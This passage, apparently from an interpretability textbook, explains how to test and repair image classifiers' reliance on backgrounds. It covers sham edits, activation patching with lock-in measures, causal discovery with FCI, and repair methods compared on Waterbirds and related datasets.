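2. Predict the size of the change before making it. If the jay logit is 0.8 below the heron logit, the wetland can explain the error only if replacing it moves the margin by more than 0.8 in the jay's favour.
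3. Replace the wetland and keep the bird's pixels, size and position.
4. Make other edits of similar size that leave the wetland in place.

The table shows made-up results.

| Edit | Jay | Heron | Jay minus heron | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.9 | −0.8 | – |
| Different wetland | 3.2 | 3.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Car park | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Woodland | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Original wetland, jay recoloured grey | 2.8 | 3.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

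Moving the jay to a different wetland involves the same cutting and pasting as moving it to the car park, so about 0.2 of the change probably comes from the pasting or from details of the original scene, and the other 1.3 from the loss of the wetland. Moving the jay to the woodland has a larger effect, but jays live in woods, so the new scene may be adding evidence for "jay" as well as removing evidence for "heron". Recolouring the jay tests the main rival explanation, that the network confused two blue birds, and shows that colour hardly matters in this example.

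If the different wetland had changed the margin by 1.4, the wetland would no longer be a good explanation. The cause would more likely be the pasting or something else in the original scene.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use the same kind of control and call it a sham edit. As a second control, they change an equally large area elsewhere, either next to the suspected feature or at random. The second control works for a small object but rarely for a background, because the bird is usually too small to provide an equally large area. The sham edit is therefore more useful for backgrounds.

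### Edits that add something new

The simplest edit is to paint the background black or grey but, as with occlusion, the painted area itself may change the logit. For this reason, Wang and Lu replace one real background with another instead of blacking it out or blurring it.

Filling a hole with an image generator has a different risk, because the generator may add something that wasn't there. Wang and Lu encountered this problem with the dog pictures in Spawrious, which don't come with separate backgrounds. To get an empty scene, they had a generator remove the dog from another picture. They made three versions of each scene, chose the one with the least sign of an animal, and rejected it if a detector still found an animal. They also checked 100 pairs of pictures for each editing method for halos, seams, new objects and traces of the old feature, and revised the method if more than 5% of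 the pairs failed.

The result can also depend on how the bird is outlined. Roder and Schweighofer varied the outlines they used to swap backgrounds during training. Outlines that were too tight left parts of the bird in the background and led to much lower worst-group accuracy, while outlines that were too loose did little harm. In a test of reliance, however, a loose outline keeps a rim of the old water around the gull, which could make the network seem to rely on water less than it does. Trying both a tight and a loose outline would show how much the choice affects the result.

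### Features that hide each other's effects

Swapping the background can leave the output unchanged even though the network relies on the background. This happened in the earlier model of a gull at sea, where either the bird or the sea was enough for the full output. One solution is to reduce the bird's contribution first. If the gull is half hidden and contributes only 0.4, the output is still 1 with the sea but falls to 0.4 without it.

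UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto scenes, has two spurious features that can hide each other in this way. In its training pictures, the background and an extra object beside the car each match the type of car 95% of the time, and both match in about 90% of the pictures. Replacing only the background leaves the object to support the same answer, so Wang and Lu also made versions with both changed. Their main analysis would still miss a fully redundant feature, because it includes a feature only if removing it alone lowers the logit by at least 0.5.

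Editing a property gradually can reveal effects that a single swap misses. Suppose someone changes the water behind a gull from blue to green in four equal steps, and the gull logit goes from 3.0 to 3.6, 4.1, 3.5 and back to 3.0. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that colour has no effect. The average size of the change per step is

(1/*K*) Σₖ |*f*(*x*ₖ) − *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁)|,

where *K* is the number of steps and *x*ₖ is the picture after step *k*. Here it is 2.2/4, or 0.55. This measure can't be negative, so even meaningless fluctuations produce a positive score. It needs a baseline, such as the score for equally large changes to a property that shouldn't matter.

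Gradual edits can also separate properties that occupy the same pixels, which a heat map can't do. For example, someone could change the colour of the water while keeping the waves, then flatten the waves while keeping the colour. Fading one whole scene into another is less informative because the pictures in between look like double exposures.

### Following the background through the network

Editing pixels shows whether the background affects the answer, but not how that effect passes through the network. Wang and Lu traced it in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, that they had trained on Waterbirds:

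1. They paired each picture with a copy that had the same bird on the opposite kind of background, land instead of water or water instead of land.
2. They ran both pictures through the network and kept the pair if the new background lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.
3. They went back to the run on the original picture and stopped it at one layer. There they replaced the internal values at the background's positions with those from the other run, and kept the values at the bird's positions.
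4. They let the remaining layers finish the calculation and recorded the logit. They repeated this separately for every layer they tested.

If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the internal values for the original picture and the copy, and *M* is 1 at background positions and 0 elsewhere, the mixed values are

(1 − *M*) · *h*⁺ + *M* · *h*⁻.

Wang and Lu calculate two measures at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the background's positions:

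locality = (sum of ‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻‖ over background positions) / (sum over all positions).

Withdrawability is the share of the background's effect on the logit that the replacement removes:

withdrawability = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit of the copy).

For example, suppose the waterbird logit is 5 with water behind the bird and 2 with land. If replacing the values at an early layer lowers the logit to 2.3, withdrawability is 0.9. If replacing the values at a late layer lowers it only to 4.6, withdrawability is 0.13. Wang and Lu call a background "locked in" once withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three tested layers in a row.

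| Waterbirds result | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the background locked in | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| Locality fell before lock-in, where both occurred | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Median depth of lock-in (0 = first layer tested, 1 = last) | 0.61 | 0.57 |

In the transformer, the median depth is about the seventh of twelve blocks. After that point, clearing the background's positions hardly changes the answer, although changing the background in the photograph still does.

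This is because each layer mixes information from different positions. By the middle of the network, the positions that show the bird can also hold information about the water, so clearing only the water's positions then can leave that information intact.

Sham edits and replacements at random positions did not produce the same pattern. The results did not depend much on which new background Wang and Lu chose. When they selected backgrounds in two different ways for 2,312 pairs, the two sets of lock-in depths had a rank correlation of 0.79.

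However, some lock-in is inevitable in a standard vision transformer, so the interesting finding is how early it happens. The model computes its answer from an extra position called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, so replacing the other positions after the last block can't change the answer.

The ResNet-50 result is more surprising. This network averages its final 7 × 7 cells before it computes the logits. A typical CUB bird covers about 13% of the picture, or six to seven cells. If lock-in lasts to the final block, those few cells must carry at least 80% of the background's effect. Wang and Lu also replaced larger areas, leaving as little as 10% of the positions unchanged, and found that lock-in came later but remained common. It would be useful to measure how much each final cell contributes.

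Wang and Lu's attempt to correct the network provides some independent support. They trained a second module to estimate what the background's positions would contain if the background were different, then applied it at each layer in turn. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with the best layer before lock-in and 86.7% with the best layer from lock-in onwards. Both figures are optimistic because they used the correct labels to choose the best layer for each picture.

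### Heat maps from late layers

Heat on the bird in a Grad-CAM map may partly come from the surrounding water, so a viewer may wrongly conclude that the network relies only on the bird. Lock-in makes this mistake more likely because Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, which comes after the median point of lock-in.

Wang and Lu describe the opposite problem, where a map keeps highlighting a feature's original location even though that location no longer controls the prediction. Deleting the highlighted cells inside the network would then have little effect, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the sea didn't matter.

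The developer can avoid both mistakes by editing the photograph instead of the late-layer cells. It also helps to compare the network's internal values for the same bird on two backgrounds. If the values in the bird's cells change, those cells contain information about the background, so heat on them is not good evidence that the network relies on the bird.

### Looking for causes without editing

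Some features are hard to edit convincingly. The shape of a bird's wing, for example, is much harder to change than the scene behind it. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) look for the causes of a classifier's predictions in the statistics of unedited photographs. Their method needs only the predictions and a list of named features for each picture, so it also works when the classifier's weights are secret.

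They sorted CUB species into nine broad groups, such as sparrows, and trained a ResNet-18 that reached 86.57% accuracy. They then condensed CUB's 312 attributes into 26, including wing shape and back pattern. An algorithm called FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables, one of which is the prediction. It deletes a link if the two variables are statistically independent, either overall or among pictures with the same values for some of the other variables. The pattern of deletions limits what each remaining link can mean:

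- **Wing shape → prediction:** wing shape is a cause of the prediction.
- **Wing shape ↔ prediction:** something missing from the list affects both, and wing shape is not a cause.
- **Wing shape ∘→ prediction:** wing shape may be a cause, something missing may affect both, or both may be true.

Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable. LIME and SHAP maps of the same classifier highlighted parts of the bird, but couldn't separate these two attributes because both belong to the wing.

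A double-headed arrow can reveal that an important feature is missing. In a simulation, Sani and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels depended on vertical bars and circles, then left circles off the list of features. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and linked rectangles, which often appeared with circles, to the prediction with a double-headed arrow.

The real bird attributes have a similar gap, because they don't include the background. Suppose the classifier recognises seabirds by the water. Long, narrow wings are common among seabirds, so wing shape would be associated with the prediction even if the classifier ignored wings. FCI might mark this link with a double-headed arrow, but it might also use "∘→", which Sani and colleagues count in favour of wing shape. Their result therefore doesn't rule out reliance on habitat.

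Adding background type to the list would help, as long as enough birds appear in unusual places. Sani and colleagues suggest checking such findings with realistic edits to the images, so the method seems most useful for deciding which edits to try.

### Repair as evidence

Another check is to retrain the network in a way that makes the suspected feature useless. If accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds rises, this supports the diagnosis, but only indirectly, because retraining produces a different network. The result suggests that the correlation in the training data caused the errors, but measuring how much the original network relied on the background requires testing that network.

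Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping is the clearest example, since it changes little besides the pairing of birds and backgrounds. They marked the bird on a coarse grid in 287 Waterbirds pictures and trained a detector to find it in the rest. They then used a generator to fill the holes left by cutting out the birds, and made each training picture by combining a bird with a randomly chosen background. This produced the large gains in worst-group accuracy reported earlier, even when the training set contained no exceptions to the correlation between bird and background.

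The gain probably did not come from more varied training pictures in general. In another experiment, they trained networks with stronger versions of standard alterations, such as blending two pictures, pasting a rectangle from one into another and changing the colours. On the worst group, these networks did no better than ordinarily trained ones when the training set had exceptions (74.3%), and much worse when it had none (15.9%). This comparison is the training equivalent of making an equally large change elsewhere in a picture.

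The gain also depended on how badly the original network did. On the easiest version of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with ordinary training and 88.9% with background swapping. On a harder version, background swapping raised it from 34.5% to 72.5%.

Roder and Schweighofer did not retrain the large pretrained models they tested. When prompted to ignore the background, Qwen3-VL did far better on the worst group of Waterbirds than CLIP or SAM 3 (38.0%), a segmentation model they used as a classifier. On the harder version of Spawrious, Qwen3-VL scored 85.7% and CLIP 90.3%, both better than the network trained with background swapping. Qwen3-VL's Waterbirds score dropped without the prompt, which suggests that it had been using the background. A prompt is less precise than a background swap because it may also make the model examine the bird more carefully.

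People can also mark the evidence that a network should use. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) marked the beak of each bird with a small square in CUB images of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks. Earlier methods penalised a network when its heat map didn't match such a mark. Tao and Shokri argue that this often fails because heat maps are unreliable and because the penalty can push the weights in the opposite direction from the label error.

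Their method alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. In the second, they hide everything outside the marked square, compute the network's features for what remains, and adjust an added layer so that the features of the full picture become more like those of the marked square.

Tao and Shokri report better accuracy on the birds, but their test with simple drawings was more informative. The networks learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, then had to classify plain triangles and circles. With 100 training drawings, accuracy was 62.3% for ordinary training, 60.6% for a heat-map penalty and 81.3% for Tao and Shokri's method. The plain shapes contained only the intended clue, so the test shows that the networks had learned to use it.

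Such gains suggest that a network wasn't making enough use of the marked feature, but they don't show what it was using instead. The marks can also be incomplete. Tao and Shokri describe the two bird species as visually identical apart from their beaks, but male blue grosbeaks also have chestnut wing bars, which a classifier could legitimately use.

In *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), the network learns which parts of the picture to use. Small added networks select which positions in the feature maps to keep and set the rest to zero. The whole system is trained on the species labels, with a penalty that gradually reduces the share of positions kept to 25% or 35%. The table compares AIM with the two Waterbirds repairs described above. The figures for AIM are the best of four settings.

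| Method and network | Needed from people | Worst-group accuracy | Without exceptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background swapping, ResNet-50 | Rough bird positions in 287 pictures | 74.9% → over 92% | 33.4% → 92.2% |
| AIM, ConvNeXt-tiny | Labels only | 81.6% → 92.7% | 39.6% → 78.1% |
| Wang and Lu's correction, ResNet-50 | An outline of every bird, even after training | 74.6% → 93.1% | – |

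AIM also raised accuracy on TravelingBirds from 59.5% to 77.4%. These gains are weaker evidence about the background than those from background swapping, because AIM doesn't target the background specifically and its added layers also improved accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs by 2 to 3 points. It is also unclear why the network should rely on the bird when the background predicts every training label perfectly. A bias towards the centre of the picture doesn't seem to explain this, since AIM was still more accurate than the ordinary network when the birds were at the edge (79.3% against 77.0%).

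Alshami and colleagues say that the parts visible through the masks directly cause the prediction. Wang and Lu's results give reason to doubt this, because a mask that keeps only the bird's positions can still let through some information about the background.

The heat maps did not reliably show whether the repair had worked. Alshami and colleagues measured the share of Grad-CAM heat that fell on the bird. With one setting on the standard Waterbirds data, that share fell from 68.3% to 63.0%, although worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.7%. With the same setting on the data without exceptions, the share stayed at 57.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 77.1%.
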